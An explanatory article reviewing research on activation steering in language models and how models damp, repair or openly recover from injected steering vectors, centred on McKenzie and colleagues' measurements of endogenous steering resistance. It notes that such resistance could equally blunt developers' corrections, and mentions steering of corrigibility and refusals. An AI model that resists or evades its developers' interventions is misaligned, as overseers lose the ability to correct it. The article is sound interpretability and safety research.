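# Steering resistance in large language models: why models can ignore or recover from activation interventions

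## What is activation steering, and what counts as resisting it?

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves by altering its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer, usually with the addition of a fixed vector. It does not require retraining the model or rewording the prompt. Researchers have used it to make models more or less sycophantic (agreeing with users whatever they claim), to induce or suppress refusals, and to move a conversation onto a chosen topic. It interests safety researchers because it acts directly on a model's internal state, so it might work where instructions do not.

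Steering sometimes has a much smaller effect than the size of the intervention would suggest, or its effect wears off partway through an answer. Steering resistance covers any process in the model that reduces or reverses the effect of an intervention that would otherwise work. It does not include cases where the intervention would have failed anyway.

### One forward pass

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass, so a 300-token answer takes about 300 forward passes.

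In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, the pass begins by turning each token into a vector, its embedding. The vector then travels through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Neither replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in:

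h_mid = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h_next = h_mid + FeedForward(Norm(h_mid))

Here h is the vector entering the layer, h_next is the vector leaving it, and Norm rescales a vector to a standard size before it enters a block. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score (a logit) per vocabulary token. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities.

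Layers only add to the residual stream, so whatever enters it stays there until a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues found hints, in the weights of some neurons and attention heads, that parts of a model read a piece of information and write back its opposite to free up room. If so, some of the components that could cancel an injected vector are part of the model's normal operation and would exist even in a model that had never been steered.

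### Making a steering vector and adding it

The basic operation fits on one line. In the notation of Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, it is

h ← h + αv

where h is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, v is the steering vector, with as many dimensions as h, and α is the steering strength, a single number. The arrow means that the sum replaces the old h. The rest of the forward pass then runs as usual, on the altered stream. A negative α pushes the other way. The operator also has to choose the layer, most often one near the middle, and the token positions. Some methods touch only a few positions in the prompt, others every token that the model generates.

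The harder part is finding a v that represents a particular concept. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran the model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at the same layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. In their best-known demonstration, the unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the vector added, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

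A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector because the two prompts differ in many ways besides the intended one. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over many pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, a method called contrastive activation addition (CAA). The prompts in each pair contained the same multiple-choice question but ended with different answer letters, one matching the behaviour and the other its opposite. They subtracted one prompt's activation at the answer letter from the other's, which cancels whatever the two prompts share, and took v as the mean of these differences across all pairs. The pairs don't have to be questions. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) built a gender vector from pairs like "He ran home" and "She ran home".

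CAA changed the behavior of the Llama 2 models considerably. On questions testing corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or modification), the 13-billion-parameter model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 when unsteered, 0.83 with the corrigibility vector added at strength 1, and 0.45 with it subtracted. In free-text responses, a sycophancy vector at strength 2 led the 7-billion-parameter model to praise a user's plan to eat only dessert, while at strength −2 the model advised against it.

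The other common source of vectors is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few ingredients. Its first half, the encoder, looks at an activation x and assigns a non-negative number f to each of a very large set of latents, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, holds one direction d for each latent and rebuilds the activation as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

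with b a constant vector. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and large totals of latent activity, and the second penalty keeps the sum short. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in text and in images. To steer with a latent, the operator uses its decoder direction as v, or forces its activity to a high value. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* was a public demonstration of this kind, online for 24 hours in May 2024.

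An SAE thus provides a set of ready-made vectors, but the set may be incomplete. The reconstructions of Templeton and colleagues accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the vectors may miss up to 35% of it. The automatically written labels for latents are also often wrong.

### Removing instead of adding

Ablation, by contrast, removes the contribution of a component or direction by setting it to zero or to a neutral value such as its average. For an SAE latent, the operation is h ← h − f·d, where f is the latent's current activation and d is its decoder direction. If the latent is inactive at a token, f is zero and ablation leaves h unchanged.

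Addition shifts the stream by the same amount whatever is already there. Suppose the stream has a component of 3 along a direction of length 1 on one prompt and −5 on another. Adding 8 units gives 11 and 3, whereas ablating the direction gives 0 in both cases. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes this as a major limitation of CAA, because the method ignores how much of the behaviour the model already shows, so the steering strength does not fully determine how the model behaves afterwards. Ablation gives the same end point every time, but its strength can't be increased. To undo an addition, a model has to remove an excess, whereas undoing an ablation means supplying something that is missing.

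### Why strength matters

The value of α means little by itself, because steering vectors and the streams that receive them vary in length. Turner and colleagues typically used values below 15, Panickssery and colleagues mostly used 1 or 2, and some of the measurements by Taimeskhanov and colleagues go up to 200, but these values can't be compared directly. The length of αv divided by the length of h is more useful. For example, a vector of length 10 at strength 2 has a scaled length of 20, which is half the length of a stream of length 40 but a twentieth of the length of a stream of length 400. Even this ratio is only a partial guide, because models are far more sensitive to some directions than to others. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) therefore calibrated each SAE latent separately, looking for the strength at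 which the model's first attempt at an answer averaged 30 out of 100 for staying on the question.

Steering at very low strength has no visible effect. This is partly because the push is small, but also because a normal activation sits in a region, called an activation plateau, where small changes barely affect later layers. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mapped the edges of this region by rotating activations at an early layer towards various directions, keeping their length constant, and measuring the change near the end of the model. At low strengths, then, there is no sharp line between a push that is too weak to work and one that the model has weakened.

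Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that when a transformer is steered at every position, its output stops depending on the prompt at very high strength. Each block reads a normalised copy of the stream, so the amount later layers can add is bounded, while the injected αv grows with α. Once αv is much larger than everything else in the stream, the final normalisation removes its size and leaves only its direction, and the next-token probabilities settle on the tokens that direction favours. With an "evil" vector at strength 200, the likeliest tokens included "murderous" and "deadly", whatever the input. The same argument limits resistance within a forward pass, because later layers can write only so much against a vector and a large enough one always outweighs them, though at that strength the model no longer gives a sensible answer.

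The usable range of strengths lies between these limits, and its upper end is fairly low. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. For most behaviours, expression of the trait peaked at low to moderate strength and then fell, while coherence fell throughout. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar loss of coherence under uniform steering in a newer and larger model, Qwen3.6-27B.

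The falling side of that curve, where stronger steering has a weaker effect, is poor evidence of resistance. The scores probably fall because the text breaks down. Bas and Novak had another language model score the text for the trait, and text that has become mostly repetition doesn't express any trait very well. The idealised model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues has no mechanism of resistance, yet the probability of most individual tokens in it also rises and then falls as α grows, because a handful of other tokens take up more of the probability. McKenzie and colleagues saw recovery at intermediate strengths, which were high enough to pull the answer off course but low enough that the model could still write a sentence.

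### Four things a failed intervention may show

Suppose an operator adds a vector for cheerfulness and the answer comes out as gloomy as before.

If a cheerfulness vector has no effect, it may never have controlled cheerfulness. Perhaps the contrasting prompts differed in something else, or the model has no single direction for the trait. When Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B to impersonate public figures such as Marie Curie, it scored 51.4 out of 100 on average, compared with 89.1 when they asked for the impersonation in the prompt. Their explanation is that a steering vector can shift a disposition but cannot add biographical knowledge. That limitation could make steering fail without any process in the model opposing it. Whether steering appears to work can also depend on how it is measured. On the multiple-choice test of Panickssery and colleagues, adding the sycophancy vector slightly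 lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it. Yet a vector for the same behaviour clearly changed the smaller model's free-text answer about dessert.

In other cases, the vector does stand for cheerfulness, but its effect shrinks as it passes through the later layers, which is called damping. Researchers can detect damping by running the model with and without the vector and comparing the two residual streams layer by layer. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that after an injection, the steered stream turned back towards the direction of the unsteered one, and the part of the difference along the injected vector decayed roughly exponentially. The decay is stronger evidence of damping than the change in direction. Two streams can come to point the same way because later layers add a lot of identical material to both, but the component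 along the injected vector can shrink in absolute terms only if some layer writes in the opposite direction.

Ablation fails differently. In self-repair, an operator removes an attention head that seems to matter for gloom, and other components change their output so that the answer changes less than expected. McKenzie and colleagues mention one form of this, the "Hydra effect", in which later layers compensate for an ablated layer. To detect self-repair, a researcher has to check whether the remaining components behave differently after the ablation.

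In the remaining case, the steering works for several sentences, but then the model breaks off with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and returns to the question, even though the vector is still being added at every token. McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance (ESR), and the evidence for it is in the transcript.

Damping and self-repair both happen inside a single forward pass, and the model doesn't comment on them in its text. ESR needs many passes because, unlike the other two, it depends on the model taking its own earlier tokens as input, which lets later passes react to off-topic tokens. These processes may well combine. McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33, although their SAE came from layer 50, because the earlier layer gave better results. They suspect that steering there left more of the network free to process and correct the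 disturbance.

Steering awareness, a model's ability to report that someone has injected a vector into its activations and to name the concept, is separate from resistance. A plateau dampens the effect of a small perturbation without the model reporting anything, and a model could in principle report an injected concept correctly but keep writing about it. Even an explicit restart does not prove that the model detected anything in its activations, because an unsteered model will sometimes restart too when off-topic text is placed at the start of its answer.

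"Resistance" is used here as it is for an electrical wire, without implying intention. *Detecting the Disturbance* describes the network as "actively" attenuating perturbations, but its experiment measured a quantity that shrinks from layer to layer. These processes are also not known to depend on the intervention's purpose. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model has no way to distinguish a beneficial vector from an adversarial one, so a process that weakens an attack on its activations may equally weaken a correction its developers want to make.

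## Do models recover while they are still being steered?

Models sometimes recover while they are still being steered, but the main measurements found that they rarely do so openly. McKenzie and colleagues released these measurements in February 2026, in a paper accepted by the machine-learning conference ICML the same year. They steered five models away from the user's question and counted the answers in which the model openly started again and then did better. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B did this in 3.8% of its steered answers, and the four smaller models each did it in under 1%.

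### How the experiment worked

The questions were 38 requests for everyday explanations, such as how to add two fractions, darn a hole in a sock or fold a fitted sheet. Without steering, the five models' average scores were between 87.8 and 91.8 out of 100. For each steered answer, McKenzie and colleagues picked an SAE latent unrelated to the question and added its decoder direction to the residual stream at every token the model generated.

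They picked the latents at random from a filtered pool. For each question, they excluded the 100 latents most active in the model's unsteered answers, because a latent relevant to the question would not distract from it. If latents had labels, a language model also rated the labels for concreteness, and the researchers dropped latents whose labels scored below the median. About half of all latents passed both filters.

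Each latent's threshold is the steering strength at which first attempts score 30 on average. It is hard to find because scores vary a lot between answers, even at the same strength. McKenzie and colleagues used probabilistic bisection, a search method that updates an estimate of where the threshold probably lies after each noisy test. Most first attempts were either largely on topic or completely derailed, so an average of 30 reflects a mix of good and useless answers more than a set of mediocre ones.

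The judge, a small Anthropic model called Claude 4.5 Haiku, received the question, the answer and the label of the steering latent. It split the answer into separate attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started over, with words like "Let me try again". Further explanation or repetition counted as part of the same attempt. The judge then scored each attempt from 0 to 100 for how well it answered the question and avoided the steered topic.

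Two rates come out of this. The multi-attempt rate is the share of all steered answers with more than one attempt. The improvement rate is the share of those multi-attempt answers in which the last attempt scored higher than the first. Their product is the headline figure:

ESR rate = multi-attempt rate × improvement rate

The definition sets no minimum gain, so a rise from 0 to 10 counts as much as a rise from 0 to 90.

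### The probability example

McKenzie and colleagues illustrate ESR with an example in which they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while adding a latent for lists of human body positions at a strength of 9.4. The model first wrote that there are several ways to calculate probability, "depending on the position of the body". For the standing position, its instructions were to lean forward with arms crossed and eyes closed and count every "ting" or "zap" felt. It had started on the sitting position when it broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!", apologised, and wrote that these methods were not real. It then described probability as a branch of mathematics and listed real ways to calculate it.

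The judge gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The second lost marks partly for a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends as it passes between materials. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the reference to leftover steering, although Snell's law has no obvious connection with body positions.

### How often it happens

| Model | Steered answers | Steering layer (depth in the model) | Multi-attempt rate | ESR rate |
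|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4,877 | 33 (41%) | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,512 | 19 (59%) | 1.2% or less | 0.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4,914 | 22 (48%) | 1.2% or less | under 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4,668 | 26 (62%) | 1.2% or less | under 1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4,948 | 16 (62%) | 0.1% | 0.1% or less |

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in about 361 of 4,877 steered answers (7.4%). Roughly half of those improved, giving about 185 successful recoveries (3.8% of all steered answers). The other 96.2% showed no successful explicit recovery.

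That 96.2% includes some answers that never went off topic and so had nothing to recover from. First attempts by Llama-3.3-70B averaged 26.3, and scores bunched at the two extremes, so perhaps a quarter of the answers were largely on topic from the start. Among the rest, the recovery rate was probably still low, closer to 5%.

The smaller models differed from the large model mainly in restarting less often. When they did restart, they improved about as often as the large model, but this comparison rests on very few cases. Gemma-2-2B, for example, restarted five times in nearly 5,000 answers. Five models from two families are too few to show whether size explains the difference in restart rates.

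Chance could also explain part of the improvement rate of one half. Restarts presumably tend to follow bad first attempts, and a score of 0 can't get worse, so some second attempts would score higher even if a restart only gave the model another try under the same steering. To find out whether restarting does more than this, McKenzie and colleagues also ran a matched-prefix test, which compares text written after a restart with other steered text.

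With steering off, none of the 7,892 answers to these questions contained a restart. That total is a little odd, because the paper describes about 2,500 trials per model, or about 12,500 for five models, and doesn't explain the difference. But even a few thousand answers with no restarts contrast sharply with a rate of 7.4%.

This control is limited because the unsteered answers averaged 90.9 out of 100, which left the models almost nothing to correct. It rules out a general tendency to restart, but it can't show whether steered models restart in response to the altered activations or to the off-topic text that those activations produced.

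### How strength affects recovery

McKenzie and colleagues also tested ten steering strengths, from three standard deviations (of the thresholds across latents) below the usual threshold to three above, with about 226 answers at each. Restarts were most common 0.3 standard deviations below the threshold, where 2.7% of answers contained one and 1.0% of answers recovered successfully. The improvement rate peaked at 83%, one standard deviation below the threshold.

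Recovery is thus confined to a fairly narrow range, where the answer has gone off topic but the text has not yet broken down.

The peak of 2.7% is well below the 7.4% in the main experiment. At each level, the sweep applied the same strength to every latent, although latents differ widely in how much they affect the model. Each strength is therefore too high for some latents and too low for others, so only some are in the range where recovery happens.

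The sweep is small, so its details are less reliable than its general shape. With 226 answers per level, 2.7% is about six restarts and 1.0% is about two recoveries. The figures also don't quite fit together as simple counts. An improvement rate of 83% requires at least six restarts, five of them successful, but five recoveries in 226 answers would be 2.2%, more than double the reported peak for the ESR rate. Smoothing or averaging might explain this. The rise and fall is still plausible because it matches how the answers read at each end of the sweep, but the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

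### Other judges, questions and vectors

The rates depend on how a language model graded the answers, so McKenzie and colleagues had four other models (GPT-5-Mini, Qwen3-32B, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini-2.5-Flash) regrade a sample of 1,000. The judges agreed 90–96% of the time on whether an answer contained more than one attempt. When two judges found several attempts, they agreed just as often on whether the score had gone up. All five judges, including the original, ranked Llama-3.3-70B highest.

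The sample deliberately included every answer with multiple attempts, so it is a good test of whether the restarts Haiku marked are real. It is a weaker test of whether Haiku missed any, because answers without a marked restart made up almost all of the full data but a much smaller part of the sample. It seems unlikely that Haiku missed many, because phrases like "Wait, that's not right" are easy to spot.

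As a second check, McKenzie and colleagues wrote 20 new questions on biology, history, economics, physics and literature, because the original 38 were all practical how-to requests. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 9.6% of 239 steered answers and recovered in 5.0%, or about 12 answers. This is close to the original result, though there are too few answers to rule out a modest difference.

In the most useful check, McKenzie and colleagues replaced the SAE latents with vectors made from 200 random Wikipedia article titles, one per title. They ran each title through Llama-3.3-70B, recorded the activations at the layer where they steer, and subtracted the mean. They then added the vectors in the usual way. The results cover 278 answers and 62 of these vectors. The model restarted in 5.4% of the answers and recovered in 3.6% (10 answers).

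The SAE vectors for Llama-3.3-70B came from layer 50 and might mean something different at layer 33, where the steering took place, so the restarts could have been a reaction to this mismatch. The model recovered about as often with the Wikipedia vectors, which came from layer 33 itself. With only ten recoveries, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.0% to 6.5%, so the true rate could be about half the rate with SAE vectors or well above it. The test is good evidence that ESR also occurs with vectors that don't come from an SAE, but weaker evidence that it is equally common with them.

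### What the rate leaves out

A model can also return to the question without saying so. If an explanation of probability drifted to sitting positions and then gradually back to dice, the judge would treat it as one attempt and the ESR rate would not include it.

McKenzie and colleagues tried to measure this silent recovery with a second, broader judge. It rated how far an answer moved from off-topic to on-topic, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether or not the model announced the change. They then had a person rate 40 of the same answers without seeing the judge's scores. The two agreed fairly well on answers with no recovery, but not on the rest. The person gave an average of only 3.3 to answers that the judge had scored 8 or higher. Some of these answers had never gone off topic. Others were entirely in a foreign language, or mixed in a little of the steered topic throughout. McKenzie and colleagues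 therefore based no figures on this judge. The 3.8% covers only the form of recovery that is easiest to see, and how common silent recovery is remains unknown.

The filter for concrete latents, by contrast, probably raises the rate. McKenzie and colleagues give "Hawaiian tourism itinerary descriptions" as an example of a concrete label, and "The assistant should reject the user's request diplomatically" as an abstract one. They dropped abstract latents because models struggle to recognise such steering as abnormal, and because it would be harder for the judge to identify off-topic answers. But safety researchers mostly steer towards abstract behaviours, such as refusal, honesty or less sycophancy, and a diplomatic refusal is less jarring than a paragraph on standing positions. We therefore can't assume that the 3.8% rate applies to vectors of that kind, and their rate may well be lower. McKenzie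 and colleagues also say they haven't tested steering towards harmful content.

The choice of layer may also have raised the rate. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 33 for Llama-3.3-70B partly because it gave clearer examples of ESR. Hodgeson (2026), in *Endogenous Steering Resistance*, an article from the company behind the research, adds that steering at layer 50 made the answers far less coherent. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the layer this way could introduce bias. It is therefore safest to read 3.8% as the rate at a favourable layer, not as an average over all the layers where someone might steer the model.

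The same choice affects the comparison between models. Steering Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 leaves 47 of its 80 layers to process the disturbance, while steering Llama-3.1-8B at layer 19 leaves 13. If later layers help with recovery, as McKenzie and colleagues suspect, the large model had an advantage besides its size. They did give one smaller model, Gemma-2-27B, a similar benefit by running every experiment at both layer 22 and layer 34 and keeping the layer with more ESR, but its rate was still under 1%.

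All answers came from runs with a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared and was meant to stop strongly steered models from getting stuck in loops. But the longer a model writes about body positions, the more the penalty counts against the words it has been using, which could help push the answer away from the steered topic. The penalty can't produce restarts alone, since the unsteered runs used the same method and contained none. It could still make restarts more common under steering, and McKenzie and colleagues don't report a run without it.

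### Evidence from other teams

No independent team appears to have repeated this experiment on the same or newer models. McKenzie and colleagues ran all the checks described so far, and all but one of these researchers work at AE Studio, which published Hodgeson's article. AE Studio announced in March 2026 that a grant from the UK AI Security Institute would fund further work, which Hodgeson says includes tests on a broader range of models. The evidence for frequent open recovery still comes from a single model, released in December 2024.

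The closest outside test is an informal one in the post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*. It asked Gemma 3 models of different sizes what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon) while steering them with the difference between "owl" and "hawk". Smaller models gave the wrong answer at some steering strengths, but the larger ones became incoherent before they called the bird an owl. This failure to steer may involve some kind of resistance, but the post measured how often the word "owl" appeared, not whether a model changed course partway through. Its author suspects that larger models mostly recall facts more robustly.

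In some other experiments, the effect of steering lasted throughout the answer. *VERS* (2026) describes a test on a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. The vector removed expressions of doubt, and the researchers added it only at paragraph breaks, about 36 times per answer. Among the sixth to tenth paragraphs, 41.8% began with doubt when the model was unsteered and 0.4% when it was steered, and the effect was just as strong at the fiftieth paragraph. This doesn't contradict ESR, because the vector pushed towards more confident reasoning rather than an unrelated topic. The vector may also have removed the means of recovery, since a phrase like "Wait, I made a mistake!" is itself an expression of doubt.

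A model's own earlier text can also keep an effect going after the steering has stopped. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) steered OLMo 3 7B for only a short stretch at the beginning of its answers to harmful requests, which kept most of the effect of steering the whole answer. In one example, with only the last token of the prompt altered, the model began with "Sorry" and went on to refuse without any further steering. So reading its own earlier text doesn't by itself help a model recover. An opening "Sorry" leads naturally into a refusal, but instructions to lean forward and count zaps fit badly with a question about probability, and the model may be correcting that mismatch.

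In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), researchers steered OLMo-2-32B in a positive or negative emotional direction and gave it a tool that removed the steering. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, about 21% at half that strength, and 4–5% under positive steering. It used the tool on about 7% of turns when steered in random directions, so it was not simply removing any steering it was under. The tool call ends the intervention, whereas Llama-3.3-70B is still being steered after a restart.

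## Why does a steered model restart, and what keeps it on topic afterwards?

There are two main accounts of why a steered model breaks off and starts again. The first is that the model monitors its internal state, and some component triggers a restart in response to activations that don't fit the question. The second is that the model responds to the text it has already written. If a question about probability is followed by a paragraph on standing positions, an apology is a fairly natural continuation, even if the model didn't write the paragraph.

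Recording a model's activations can't show whether it restarts because of the steering vector or because of the off-topic text it has already written, since both affect the activations. A better test separates the two, either by giving the model the off-topic text without steering or by steering it while its answer so far is on topic.

### Off-topic text without steering

McKenzie and colleagues ran a prefilling control on Llama-3.3-70B. They took steered answers that had gone off topic, copied the first 500 to 2,000 characters of each, and placed this text at the start of a new answer as if the model had written it. The model then continued without steering. For comparison, they also ran the model on the same questions with steering on throughout and no supplied text.

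| Condition | Answers | Restarted | Restarts that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, 500 characters supplied | 200 | 7.0% | about 95% |
| No steering, 1,100 characters supplied | 192 | 13.5% | about 95% |
| No steering, 1,500 characters supplied | 177 | 11.3% | about 95% |
| No steering, 2,000 characters supplied | 109 | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steering throughout, no text supplied | not given | 2–3% | about 50% |

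Across the four lengths, the unsteered model restarted in about 11% of answers, but it never restarted when it wrote the whole answer itself. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the steering vector is needed only to produce that text.

Steering also seems to make recovery harder. Multiplying the two rates gives a successful restart in roughly 7–13% of the unsteered answers, but in only 1–1.5% of the steered ones. This is probably because the vector acts on every token, so it can make the model less likely to apologize and can also pull its second attempt off topic.

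The evidence that steering makes restarts less frequent is weaker than it looks. McKenzie and colleagues selected questions on which the steered model had stayed off topic for a while, because they needed long off-topic openings. This excluded cases where the model restarted early, which is why the comparison rate is 2–3% rather than the 7.4% of the main experiment. The shortest openings show no difference when compared with 7.4%. The researchers also didn't keep the steered counts for each length of text, so the 2–3% is hard to check.

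The difference in success is better supported, since about half of restarts improved in the main experiment too. It is also less surprising. The model normally scores around 90 on these questions without steering, so nearly any second attempt will score higher than a paragraph about body positions.

This evidence doesn't rule out internal monitoring. Off-topic text can be enough to trigger a restart, but the vector might add a signal of its own. Testing this would require keeping the vector on, replacing the off-topic text with on-topic text, and counting how often the model still restarts. Off-topic text is also a fairly weak trigger, because around nine in ten of the unsteered answers contained no restart. Some of those answers may have gradually returned to the question without an explicit restart.

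### The answer after a restart

The steering vector is still active after a restart, but the second attempt doesn't drift off topic as the first did. The simplest explanation is that once an answer contains a few sentences about dice and outcomes, more sentences about them become likely, even under steering.

McKenzie and colleagues tested this with the matched-prefix experiment, based on 447 episodes in which Llama-3.3-70B had restarted and improved. Steered answers with no supplied text averaged 8.7 out of 100. When the researchers supplied an on-topic opening of matched length and let the steered model continue, the average rose to 30.4. The text the model had written after its own restarts, also under steering, averaged 54.5.

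An on-topic opening raised the score by 21.8 points, while a natural restart raised it by 45.8. Momentum therefore accounts for a little under half of the improvement, and about 24 points remain unexplained.

The remainder might reflect an internal process that keeps countering the vector after the restart, but there are more ordinary explanations. In a natural second attempt, the context includes a failed first attempt and an explicit admission of error, which an on-topic opening alone doesn't provide. An admission such as "These methods are not real" identifies what to avoid, and the model can draw on it in later forward passes.

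The repetition penalty may also contribute, if these runs used the same setting as the main experiment. In a natural second attempt, the penalty penalizes the off-topic words the model has already written, but after a supplied on-topic opening, it penalizes words about probability.

Selection is perhaps the most serious candidate explanation for the gap. The 54.5 average covers only the 447 restarts that succeeded, while continuations from a supplied opening presumably weren't selected this way. In the main experiment, about half of all restarts failed to improve. If second attempts in that half scored around 9, the average over all restarts would be about 32, close to the 30.4 for a supplied opening. The 9 is only an illustration, and the failed attempts may have scored higher, but selection could in principle account for the whole gap. Generating many new continuations from the point just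 after each apology, and scoring all of them, would give a fairer comparison.

### The 26 latents

The most direct evidence for internal monitoring comes from a group of SAE latents in Llama-3.3-70B. McKenzie and colleagues generated one unsteered answer to each of their 38 questions, then shuffled the answers so that each question was followed by the answer to another. They then used a search tool from Goodfire, which trained the SAE, to find 26 latents whose activity differed between the matched and shuffled pairs.

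This search involved no steering. The latents respond differently to an answer that doesn't belong to its question, and that mismatch could be detected from the text just as well as from the activations. Even if the latents help cause restarts, that wouldn't be evidence for the first account over the second.

Fourteen of the latents were clearly more active on the shuffled answers, four showed a small and uncertain difference in the same direction, and eight tended to be more active on the matched ones. The strongest, with an average activity of 0.055 on shuffled answers and 0.007 on matched ones, is labelled for transitions in definitions of technical terms. Another of the strongest is labelled for the acknowledgements sections of formal documents. A latent labelled for dismay or realising a mistake showed almost no difference. Labels are often wrong, so this isn't decisive, but these latents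 don't look like the parts of an error detector.

McKenzie and colleagues then ablated the latents while steering the model.

| Questions and latents ablated | Answers | Multi-attempt rate | ESR rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 38, none | 4,877 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Original 38, all 26 | 4,875 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Original 38, random latents | 14,450 | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| New 20, none | 239 | 9.6% | 5.0% |
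| New 20, the 18 more active off topic | 239 | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| New 20, the 8 more active on topic | 240 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| New 20, all 26 | 238 | 5.9% | 3.8% |

Ablating the latents reduced restarts by about a quarter on the original questions. First attempts were no worse, averaging 27.4 compared with 26.3 without ablation, so the ablation didn't simply damage the model. The remaining restarts succeeded about half the time, as they had without ablation. The latents seem to affect whether the model restarts but to have little effect on the quality of what follows.

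Removing any 26 active latents might have disturbed the model enough to prevent restarts. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues removed three random sets of 26, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, using the same questions and random seeds. Restarts became slightly more common, though by no more than chance could explain. The original fall in restarts therefore depends on which latents they removed.

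Three-quarters of the restarts still occurred, however. The model may have other ways to restart, and the SAE covers only one of its 80 layers, so it would miss most of a mechanism spread across several. Or the latents may contribute only modestly to a process that doesn't depend on any particular set of them.

McKenzie and colleagues had used the same 38 questions to find the latents and to test them, which could have exaggerated the effect. They therefore repeated the ablation on 20 new questions and report that ESR fell by 30–45%. That range applies only to the two smaller groups of latents. Ablating all 26 lowered the ESR rate by 24%, from 5.0% to 3.8%. This is a drop from about 12 recoveries to about 9, which could easily be chance. The fall in restarts, from about 23 without ablation to between 11 and 14 with it, is somewhat more convincing.

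### Why latents of both signs matter

Ablating the eight latents that are not more active off topic had at least as large an effect on restarts as ablating the 18 that are, and ablating all 26 had no more effect than ablating either group alone. If the 18 detect that an answer has gone wrong, ablating them should reduce restarts, and ablating the other eight should do little or nothing. McKenzie and colleagues had not predicted these results. They suggest that the eight may inhibit or gate other parts of a more complicated circuit, but leave the question open.

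Each condition had so few restarts that noise may explain why removing all 26 had no extra effect. It is also possible that some of the eight help to write the apology and don't detect anything. Their labels include correcting or clarifying a statement, backtracking after a provocation and realising a mistake. Removing them could reduce restarts by making the model less likely to write "Wait, I made a mistake!", even if everything that normally leads up to those words were intact.

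The timing of the latents' activity is suggestive but not conclusive. Across 146 successful restarts, the 26 latents were on average 4.4 times as active in the off-topic part as in 50 answers that were correct from the start. Their activity began to fall shortly before the apology and afterwards stayed at 2.1 times the level in the correct answers. McKenzie and colleagues chose a separate set of latents by searching labels for words like "apologize". The activity of these latents rose as the restart approached and peaked just after it began.

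But the 50 comparison answers had never gone off topic, so the comparison shows that the latents respond to off-topic writing, which is what the search had selected them for. Linking the latents to restarts would require showing that they are more active in off-topic answers that restart than in those that don't.

### A weaker claim in the final version

The first version of the paper presented the ablation as causal evidence for "dedicated internal consistency-checking circuits" and stated that self-correction was "triggered by detecting deviation from expected activation patterns". It did not include the prefilling control or the matched-prefix experiment. It also called the 26 latents "off-topic detectors", though it noted that only about half of them fitted the name.

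In the final version, McKenzie and colleagues use the term "self-correction-associated latents". They still hold that these latents are causally involved in open restarts, but they do not claim a "cleanly characterized off-topic-detection circuit". The weaker claim is right because the ablation supports a causal role, but the statement about deviations in activation patterns is hard to defend now that ordinary text, with no injected vector, has produced the same behaviour.

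McKenzie and colleagues still use some of the earlier language elsewhere. On their project page, they describe all 26 latents as ones that "fire during off-topic content", and in the lay summary of the final paper, they write that the model sometimes "notices the problem mid-answer". The word "notices" is harmless if it means responding to a mismatch in the text, but it would mislead readers who took it to mean that the model had detected the steering.

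### Invented reasons for a steered answer

A model can also build on its own words instead of correcting them. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) steered five models with up to 9 billion parameters while they answered yes-or-no questions with a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They made a CAA vector from activations at the last token before this reasoning began, contrasting questions the model went on to answer "yes" with those it answered "no". Adding this vector during the reasoning often reversed the answer, and did so more often than adding random vectors of the same length.

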